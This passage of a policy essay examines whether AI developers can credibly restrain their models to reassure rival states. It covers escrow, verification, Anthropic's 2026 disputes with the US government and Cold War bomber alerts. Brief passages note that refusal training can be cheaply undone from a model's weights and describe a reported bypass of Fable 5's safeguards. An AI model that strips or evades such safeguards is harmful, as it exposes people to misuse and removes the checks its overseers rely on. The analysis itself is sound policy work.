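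The main argument against restraint that outsiders cannot check is that a breach damages a developer's reputation only if someone discovers it. A developer that can secretly undo its restriction therefore has little reason to fear a tied-hands cost, and an insincere developer may be willing to bear the sunk and installment costs that remain.

### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds off if the chance of exploitation, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is no greater than the loss from attacking first. A rival that thinks it would lose five times as much from exploitation as from attacking first can therefore tolerate a risk of up to 20%.

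This threshold can be applied to the earlier example, again with illustrative numbers. After a restriction it couldn't check, the government put the chance that the sender was insincere at 57%, which is far too high. A restriction it could check brought that down to 14%, which is low enough. But if the government also expects one in ten sincere senders to change their minds later, the risk rises to 23% and it attacks after all.

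As Patell and Guest expect, the rival's uncertainty about the technology helps. If the government thinks the sender has only an even chance of ever gaining a decisive advantage, the 23% risk falls to about 11%, and the government can hold off. But under the restriction that nobody could check, the risk is still around 30%.

### Putting something in escrow

Patell and Guest consider escrow as one way to make a promise harder to break. A neutral party holds something valuable and returns it only if the sender keeps its word. This is a reducible cost, so it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to punish a breach. The sender could deposit money, other assets or computing power, and the deposit could in principle be as large as the parties needed.

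Deciding when to return the deposit is difficult. If it is returned on a fixed date, the sender can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the sender can keep using. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit a set time after the United States reached a certain level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

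The right amount is also hard to set. A deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive country may be politically impossible, and AI-driven economic growth could later make it too small. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. A country with a decisive advantage might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could deter this by destroying the deposit as soon as it saw an attack on a rival, so the aggressor would have to strike the rival and the holder at once.

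A single developer could use escrow on a smaller scale. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a valuation of almost $1 trillion in June 2026 and was preparing to go public. A valuation is not cash, but a company of that size could probably find a few hundred million dollars for a deposit if its directors thought the dispute was serious enough. Depositing chips would be harder, because a developer that rents its computing power has none to deposit, and one that owns chips may find that its government won't let it put them under a foreign government's control.

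The escrow deposit needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of detection. Suppose that secretly breaking a 60-day block would earn a developer $100 million. If the neutral party is certain to find out, a deposit slightly above $100 million removes the temptation. If it has a one in ten chance of finding out, the deposit must be more than $1 billion. If it has no chance, no deposit is large enough, so escrow still requires some verification.

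In one respect, escrow suits developers better than states, because a developer's profit from breaking a short restriction on one function is limited and a deposit can exceed it. But if the developer thinks it is close to a system that will dominate its industry, even a deposit that used up most of its cash might not be enough.

### Giving up the option

Patell and Guest's other main reply is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action now that makes a later harm extremely difficult or impossible. A rival confident that the guarantee was real would no longer have to judge the sender's intentions. For AI, this could mean building models that lack certain dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks.

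Neither is easy. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a model becomes more capable overall, so the developer would have to suppress them deliberately. Developers also cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo common forms of refusal training. A model that was harmless in itself could still help invent a weapon or build a successor without the same limits.

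The rival would have to verify both that the models it knows about are safe and that there are no others. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centers. Patell and Guest also discuss building limits into AI chips, but that technology may take several years to develop.

They consider two more speculative devices:

- **Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To reassure anyone, they would have to make up a large part of a country's arsenal, and nobody could be able to trick them into detecting an attack that had not happened.
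- **Automatic degradation** would lock or destroy some of the sender's own assets if it attacked first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centers. There is a partial precedent in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

A developer has no arsenal to convert into active shields, but it could set up a form of automatic degradation by instructing its computing provider to cut off service if an independent auditor reported a breach. The developer would then need great confidence in the auditor, because a competitor that could trigger a false report could shut the developer down.

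A developer could also delete a model. It would give up a great deal to send this signal, but the rival would have trouble confirming that no copy survived, and the developer's staff would still know how to train another. Deleting a model with no copies left is also harder to undo than recalling bombers, because the developer would have to train a new model if the danger returned, while a commander could simply launch the bombers again. In general, the more firmly a commitment rules out harm, the harder it is to reverse, and the less willing a cautious developer will be to make it first.

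### Pausing together

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that a developer achieves little by pausing alone. Posted on June 4, 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it discusses the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and society could keep up. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did the same in a way it could verify.

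Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought cheating would be tempting because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a developer that kept going could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technologies, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. It said a single developer could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change which developer was ahead.

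Anthropic was writing about how to slow AI development, not how to calm a dispute. A lone pause might fail to slow the industry but still reassure a government that was afraid of one developer. That government would face the same problem of concealment, however, and would also have to consider internal deployment. Withdrawing Claude, Anthropic's model, from public use would not affect its work inside the company, where by May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software.

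The position also suited Anthropic commercially, because it could continue at full speed until somebody built a verification system. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the call came close to the company's planned share offering. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Officials in those countries would have reason to question Anthropic's motives. But these doubts support its main point, because a rival that distrusts a developer has more need to check what the developer does.

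Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China would have good reason to want a joint pause in the race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. People who favor racing assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but conclude that it is a reason not to race. Such a powerful system would give the losing side a reason to attack before it was completed, would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and would give the few people in charge enormous power over their own country.

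If so, each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what its rival does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a state would do best to race whatever its rival did.

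With these payoffs, it takes very little trust to hold back. If the chance that the rival will hold back is *q*, a state can expect 10*q* points from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *q* is above about 11%. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. If the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, the other could lose its independence, which is surely much worse than 0. Suppose a state that holds back alone gets −20 and one that races alone gets 9. Both states still prefer joint restraint, but each now needs to be more than 95% sure that the other will hold back, so even the 86% belief that checking produced in the earlier example would not be enough.

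Katzke and Futerman recognize that a shared interest in stopping may not be enough. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that puts its own survival first would build it. One side could avoid this by credibly committing to hold back if the other does too. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did so has this form, but Katzke and Futerman consider public statements a relatively weak way to commit.

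They are more optimistic than Anthropic about verification. They think a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide because of its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and staff, and that inspectors could distinguish it from civilian AI. Both views may be right, since a national project on that scale would probably attract attention, but a developer might be able to restart one paused training run unnoticed in a data center already busy with other work.

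## The case that a developer is the wrong sender

Even if a rival could check a restriction perfectly, it would still need to know who else had the model. An American president controlled the missiles as well as the bombers, but a developer that withdraws a model from the public may keep using it, leave it with business partners, and have no say over copies it has already supplied to its own government. That government may also have the legal power to make the developer lift the restriction. A rival could therefore learn a good deal about the developer from a sincere and expensive restriction, but very little about the state it fears.

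Anthropic's dealings with Washington in 2026 are a good test of this argument because they produced court filings as well as press statements. But they involve only one company and one administration, and the two were on bad terms, so another developer might fare differently.

### Who had Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations a preview version of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, but did not release it to the public. According to Nolan (2026), the company was concerned that the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Its program, Project Glasswing, was meant to help defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

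Anthropic's named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organizations also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries and including providers of power, water and health care. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. Anthropic kept a similar limit on later versions. Its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that Mythos 5.1 went only to a small set of vetted organizations.

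The American government had the model too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. The court cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying the model by about mid-April. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

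A foreign government outside the program still gained something from the limit. Criminals could not get the model, and its hospitals and power stations probably ran software that Glasswing partners were repairing. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws now took longer than finding them. Anyone who knows about an unfixed flaw can exploit it, and an American agency with the same model could look for such flaws itself. Whether or not the NSA did so, a Chinese or Russian official would have had to allow for the possibility.

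Judging by who had access, the limit probably left rival governments safer from criminals but more exposed to the United States. This does not show how officials in Beijing or Moscow felt. Anthropic gave a cybersecurity reason for holding the model back and did not offer the limit to any foreign state as reassurance, so those officials had no assurance to accept or reject.

Such an assurance would soon have lost its value anyway. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards. Anthropic resembled a Cold War manufacturer that refused to sell bombers on the open market while its own government and some of its government's allies kept theirs.

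### The June withdrawal

Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview. Two months later, the government intervened over its successor.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. The company said that in the preceding weeks it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers. None of them had found a universal way to bypass them.

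The government's account of what happened next comes mainly from an unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. Another company claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, which alarmed the administration. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a license to provide either model abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States, and would face penalties for violations. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

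Anthropic disputed that there was much cause for alarm. It said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the concern was about Fable 5, whereas Axios' official spoke of Mythos. It had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and concluded that the bypass was narrow and exposed no capability that other public models lacked. It therefore objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

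The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) quotes the New York Times calling it "unusually expansive" because it could stop staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the models. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. In Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers told other AI companies to consider whether they needed such checks.

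| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, with some US agencies following |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 further organizations, once they met security requirements |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | A small number of trusted partners |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
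| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | The public, worldwide |

The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organizations on June 26. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at over 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5's other partners, including those abroad, had to wait while Anthropic and the government worked out how to widen access.

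By then Anthropic had changed the product and made several promises. It said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, although the classifier would also stop more harmless programming requests. The company committed itself to:

- giving government evaluators early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release;
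- telling the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- providing staff and computing power for joint security research;
- working with the government and other companies toward a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic described these as commitments that built partly on existing work, and did not say whether the government had demanded them. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

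Anthropic might have avoided the order by agreeing to hold Fable 5 back. According to the official, the letter was a response to the failed request. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to voluntarily pull Fable from the market.

The order's coverage of Mythos 5 suggests otherwise, because Anthropic had already restricted that model to trusted partners. Project Glasswing had foreign members, so officials may have wanted to limit access to Americans. They may also have wanted a restriction that Anthropic could not undo. The company could have ended a voluntary pause at any time, while the controls stayed in force until the Commerce Department lifted them. That difference could have mattered more than Anthropic's cooperation to officials who needed a few weeks to strengthen their own systems.

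The published accounts do not make clear whether officials made one request or two. Axios describes a request to pause the release, while Politico's report concerns a model already on the market. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter came. Neither Axios nor Bove says how long the officials wanted Anthropic to wait, or whether they offered to forgo export controls in return.

Little in this would have reassured a foreign government. The order treated foreigners' access as the danger, and American companies and agencies were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The order, as Anthropic described it, would not have stopped the company's American employees from using both models internally the whole time.

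### The limits the Pentagon rejected

In June the government thought Anthropic had restricted its models too little, but in a dispute that had begun months earlier, the Pentagon thought Anthropic had restricted them too much.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

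That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, and Anthropic believed that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage sensitive government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

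Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon would have up to six months to replace Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help in the meantime.

Between February and June, the government threatened to use the law to remove one restriction and imposed another. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the dispute did not test whether the act gives the government that power. A rival relying on an American developer's restriction would still have to consider that Washington might try to reverse it. A developer might not avoid this problem by withdrawing from military work altogether. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move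 the Pentagon off Claude, but the administration wanted to set the timetable itself.

Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. The Pentagon canceled an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that did not care about autonomous weapons would have had little reason to take that risk. In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers similarly argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and quietly subverted its systems instead of arguing in public.

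But a foreign government that learned Anthropic was sincere would also have learned that the Pentagon wanted the limits gone, and that Hegseth had told Anthropic he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that government was worried about American autonomous weapons, the dispute gave it more reason for alarm than reassurance.

### Whether Anthropic could recall Claude

Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the Pentagon's four-page memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. If he had been right, Anthropic would have had something close to a bomber commander's power to recall a weapon already on its way.

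Court filings show that Anthropic had no such power. It supplies a model to the Pentagon or to a contractor, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask the model or "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon could test and reject. The California court found all this undisputed and noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company's position is that it has no "kill switch".

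The two disputed limits were also only terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the Pentagon complied. A foreign government that trusted Anthropic completely would still have had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word.

Developers can therefore recall some copies of a model and not others. Anthropic could cut off the public versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening the order arrived, because their users depended on a service it controlled. For the developer, a copy on a classified military network is more like a launched missile. The developer can't call it back, although the Pentagon can still turn it off. A rival government is likely to fear the military copy more than the public ones.

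A remote off switch would give the developer more control, but few armed forces would depend on a system that a supplier could disable during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar objection to the California decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon. He argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A developer's own government therefore has good reason to refuse it the power that would make it more credible to a rival. Positive control avoided this problem because the bomber crews and the people giving the "go" order served the same government.

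Judges have so far disagreed about the designation. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the designation violated one of the laws. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 under the other law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

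Both courts could be right about the technology. The California court's finding concerned copies already in use, while the appeals court was worried about how Anthropic might design a model. Anthropic acknowledged in its brief that it could influence military uses of Claude before deployment. A developer could reassure a rival by building a model that is bad at a dangerous task, but the appeals court's reasoning suggests that the developer's own government could treat this as a reason to exclude the developer.

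On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open as of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and keep Anthropic's products out of defense work.

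During the dispute, Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions. Anthropic wanted only to decide what it would sell, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. If Anthropic and the court are both right, a developer can keep its own product out of a weapon but cannot promise that the weapon will not exist.

### When a developer's restraint could still count

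Some disputes are about harm that the developer does control. In the earlier example of a 60-day block, the foreign government feared what criminals could do with a public service, and the developer could block the function they used without having to speak for its own government's armed forces.

The end of the June withdrawal partly supports this. The American government was worried about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic improved them, and officials lifted the controls. Researchers at the Commerce Department had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both extraordinarily strong. So the developer controlled the safeguards that worried the government, and the government could check them. But the official quoted by Axios had expected the lockdown to last only a few weeks in any case, so the controls might have ended at about the same time if Anthropic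 had changed much less.

Another reply is that rivals may not distinguish a developer from its government. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, describes how Chinese military thinkers took the match as evidence of what AI could do for command in war. Anthropic's court papers could encourage officials in Beijing to see little difference between the company and the US government, since the papers describe Anthropic as committed to defending the United States and defeating its authoritarian adversaries.

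If Chinese officials see an American developer as part of the American state, they might treat its restriction as an American concession. But they would also suspect that Washington had approved the restriction because it gave up nothing important. And anyone who followed the Pentagon dispute would know that Anthropic and the US government can want opposite things. A rival that believes the two act as one might therefore be more likely to notice a developer's restraint, but no more likely to be convinced by it.

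In an earlier case, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. The next month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

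Microsoft was in a stronger position than Anthropic in two respects. It ran the service on its own servers, so it could switch it off, and it was refusing a foreign government rather than its own. But it could control only its own part of the surveillance. Microsoft enforced a real limit at some cost to its business, but if the unit moved its recordings to another supplier, the people in them were no safer.

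A developer's restriction would reassure a rival country more if the developer's government backed it. In the 60-day example, the government could require other developers to block the same function, stop its own agencies from using it against the rival, and promise not to order the developer to restore it. The rival would then have an assurance from a party that controlled much more of the threat.

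The June controls show that Washington can act this quickly. A single letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer the same evening. But export controls are poorly suited to reassuring foreigners, because they deny a capability to people abroad and leave it available at home. To calm a dispute with another state, the government would have to limit what its own military and intelligence agencies could do, and the other state would find those limits very hard to verify. A later administration could also reverse the policy.

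Governments might need weeks to agree on such terms, but a developer can restrict its own model the same day. The developer could therefore act first and then ask its government to endorse the restriction. If the government declined, the rival would at least know that it still had to worry about the government's intentions.

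## Whether bomber alerts, recalls and stand-downs calmed anyone

An American president controlled far more of the threat than an AI developer does, so if visible, reversible restraint ever calmed a nuclear rival, the history of bombers is the most likely place to find an example. The clearest evidence would be that Soviet leaders feared the bombers, saw them turn back or stand down, and then relaxed their own forces.

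Moscow faced this situation, or something close to it, four times. In 1958 it learned that American bombers had flown toward Soviet territory on false alarms and then turned back. In 1962 and 1969 Washington raised its bomber alert and later lowered it. In 1991 Washington took its bombers off alert altogether.

### The 1958 complaint at the United Nations

In November 1957, General Power of Strategic Air Command said in Paris that American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs were constantly in the air. Ten days later, in an interview with the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr., Khrushchev warned that such flights could start a war by accident. Moscow had hardly discussed accidental war before then, according to *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a report by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign radio for the US government.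 The Air Force's trial of continuous airborne alert in Maine was still about a year away, so Khrushchev was probably responding more to Power's statement than to anything Soviet radar had detected.

The dispute reached the United Nations the following April, after the news agency United Press reported that bombers took off toward the Soviet Union whenever American radar showed blurred objects that might be missiles. The objects turned out to be meteors or electronic interference. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko protested on April 18 in a statement that the United Nations circulated.

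Gromyko noted that, according to American generals, the bombers had so far returned to base as soon as the alarm proved false. But he asked what would happen if generals with frayed nerves failed to realize in time that a meteor was not a missile, and the bombers kept flying toward the Soviet border. He said the Soviet Union would then have to act immediately to protect itself. He also asked what would happen if the Soviet air force sent up its own bombers, since meteors appear on Soviet radar too. Two fleets launched on false alarms could meet over the Arctic, and each side would take the other's bombers as proof of a real attack.

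Positive control partly answers the point about slow generals, because the bombers did not need a recall order to turn back, but it does not answer the point about the two fleets. The flights gave Washington more time to think, but they also gave Moscow a new worry, because a Soviet commander watching the bombers approach might have had to decide how to respond before they reached their turning point.

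President Eisenhower had voiced the same worry a month before Gromyko, though about American flights over Soviet territory rather than bombers on alert. In March 1958, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he remarked that his military advisers had pressed him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving toward the United States. He thought Soviet leaders might have the same attitude and mistake an overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

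Washington first responded by pointing to positive control. It then proposed a safeguard against surprise attack that Moscow could check, an international inspection zone in the Arctic. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, urged Khrushchev to support the plan as a way to reduce both countries' fears.

The Security Council held five meetings on the complaint between April 21 and May 2, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1958*. At the last, ten members voted for the inspection zone and the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet Union's own resolution called on the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft toward other countries' frontiers. Nine members voted against it, Sweden abstained, and only the Soviet Union voted for it.

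The UN Security Council's *817th Meeting* (1958) records how each side explained the result. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, took the veto as proof that Moscow did not believe its own complaint. He suspected that Moscow wanted American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". The Soviet representative, Arkady Sobolev, replied that inspection would not stop the flights. He said the Americans had insisted, for propaganda, on a vote they knew they would lose.

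Both accusations had some basis. Before the debate, the State Department official Walmsley had listed the advantages of an American resolution in *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*. They included putting pressure on Moscow and a chance to "dramatize Soviet intransigence". Moscow aimed its warnings mostly at foreigners. Over 21 weeks from late November, the American monitors counted 119 Soviet radio commentaries on the flights, 76 of which mainly stressed that a bomb might fall on one of America's allies. Soviet listeners heard three of the 119. In the week of Gromyko's protest and the week after, the total rose to 249, of which Soviet listeners heard 15. Soon after the Council voted, the campaign almost stopped.

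So the complaint is poor evidence of how frightened Soviet leaders were, but better evidence that recallability gave them no reason to stop complaining. They knew about the returning bombers and still asked for an end to the flights, not for better ways to recall them. Western officials also assured them that the bombs on board were not armed, but Moscow could not inspect the bombers to check. Soviet commentators ignored this assurance, and Khrushchev ridiculed a British minister who repeated it.

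Moscow also had a reason to refuse inspection even if its fear was genuine. Khrushchev told Canada's prime minister that the Soviet Union could not accept measures that might weaken its defenses while American bombers flew in the Arctic and American bases surrounded it. In 1958 it had far fewer long-range bombers than the United States and hardly any missiles that could reach American cities, so inspectors might have discovered how weak it was. Schelling acknowledged two years later that observers could do harm if they helped an enemy find a country's retaliatory weapons or learn when they were out of action.

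The publicity also troubled Eisenhower. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, Christian Herter, then the department's second-ranking official, describes the president's "real distress" that press releases apparently approved by the Pentagon had led to the Soviet protest. Herter found no breach of security, and the "Fail Safe" idea had been public since November 1957. But he thought the State Department and the president should review such releases in future because of their effect abroad. The Air Force had been explaining its safety procedure to Americans, but Moscow had paid more attention to the direction the bombers were flying.

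### Airborne alert during the Cuban missile crisis

On October 22, 1962, Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that the navy would blockade the island. Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept about one in eight of its B-52s in the air around the clock. It also spread more than 180 of its smaller B-47s among some 30 civilian and military airfields, so that a Soviet strike on a few bases could not destroy them all. Much of this was easy to notice. People near the civilian airports could see the bombers arrive, and on October 24 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, told his crews over uncoded radio how serious the situation was.

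Khrushchev commented directly on the flights. On October 27, an American U-2 spy plane collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The next day, in his letter agreeing to withdraw the missiles, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether such an intruder could not easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber, which might push the Soviet Union to a fateful step. He added that the danger was greater because the United States had long ago announced that it kept nuclear bombers on continuous patrol.

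Eisenhower had feared this in 1958, at a much less dangerous time. Khrushchev mentioned the bomber patrol because it made every other American aircraft harder to interpret, and he did not mention that the bombers could turn back.

Lowther, who directed the Air Force's School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies, considers the crisis the best example of what bombers can achieve. In his account, Power filled air bases in the Southeast with bombers ready to attack Cuba, Soviet intelligence noticed, and this signal, combined with preparations for an invasion, made Moscow withdraw its missiles. Strategic Air Command's historians, however, recorded bombers leaving Florida to make room for the tactical aircraft that would have supported an invasion. The alert may still have frightened Soviet leaders, but it was one of several pressures on them, and they also won concessions. According to the Wilson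 Center's Cold War history bulletin, Washington agreed to lift the blockade, promise not to attack Cuba, and privately assure Moscow that American Jupiter missiles would soon leave Turkey.

Even if Lowther is right, he is describing a successful threat. To count as reassurance, the bombers' return to base would have had to help end the crisis, and it came too late. Strategic Air Command stayed on heightened alert for more than two weeks after Khrushchev's letter, while the two governments argued over inspection and the Soviet Il-28 bombers still in Cuba. Kennedy lifted the blockade on November 20, once Khrushchev had agreed to remove the Il-28s, and around the same time both sides began returning their forces to normal readiness. They stood down as part of carrying out a bargain they had already made. This resembled the synchronized relaxation Schelling had recommended, although the two sides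 improvised it.

Kennedy was unwilling to leave the Soviet Il-28s 90 miles from Florida, even though a Soviet commander could have recalled them as easily as Power could recall a B-52.

### Nixon's secret alert of October 1969

For more than two weeks in October 1969, American forces around the world raised their readiness on orders from President Nixon. He kept the alert secret from the public but wanted Moscow to detect it, so the Pentagon chose measures that Soviet intelligence would notice but might not find threatening in themselves. Most of the commanders who carried out the measures did not know the purpose.

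The alert ended with a bomber operation called Giant Lance. On October 27, 18 B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons took off from California and Washington State and approached the Soviet Union from the Arctic, according to an article in Breaking Defense by Jim Doyle, a former Los Alamos weapons expert.

The political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode from declassified records in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). They concluded that Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to think he might do something reckless in Vietnam, so that they would press North Vietnam to accept a settlement. Nixon called this his "madman theory". Soviet intelligence probably noticed the unusual activity, but Sagan and Suri found no sign that it led Moscow to press Hanoi. Doyle is harsher, writing that neither capital "got the message".

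Moscow could have noticed the alert without understanding it. Nixon did not announce what he wanted or tie the alert to a deadline, so Soviet monitors could have counted extra bombers and ships without any way to connect them with Vietnam. On October 20, in the middle of the alert, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nixon that Moscow was ready to begin talks on limiting strategic weapons. Soviet leaders might have done this whether they believed Nixon was a madman or had seen nothing to worry about.

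Lowther thinks the alert had another purpose and that it succeeded. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that year, and he says Moscow asked Washington to stay neutral while the Soviets attacked China with nuclear weapons. In his account, Nixon refused, threatened to attack the Soviet Union if it went ahead, and sent the bombers to back up the threat. Lowther says Chinese sources confirm both the threat and its success.

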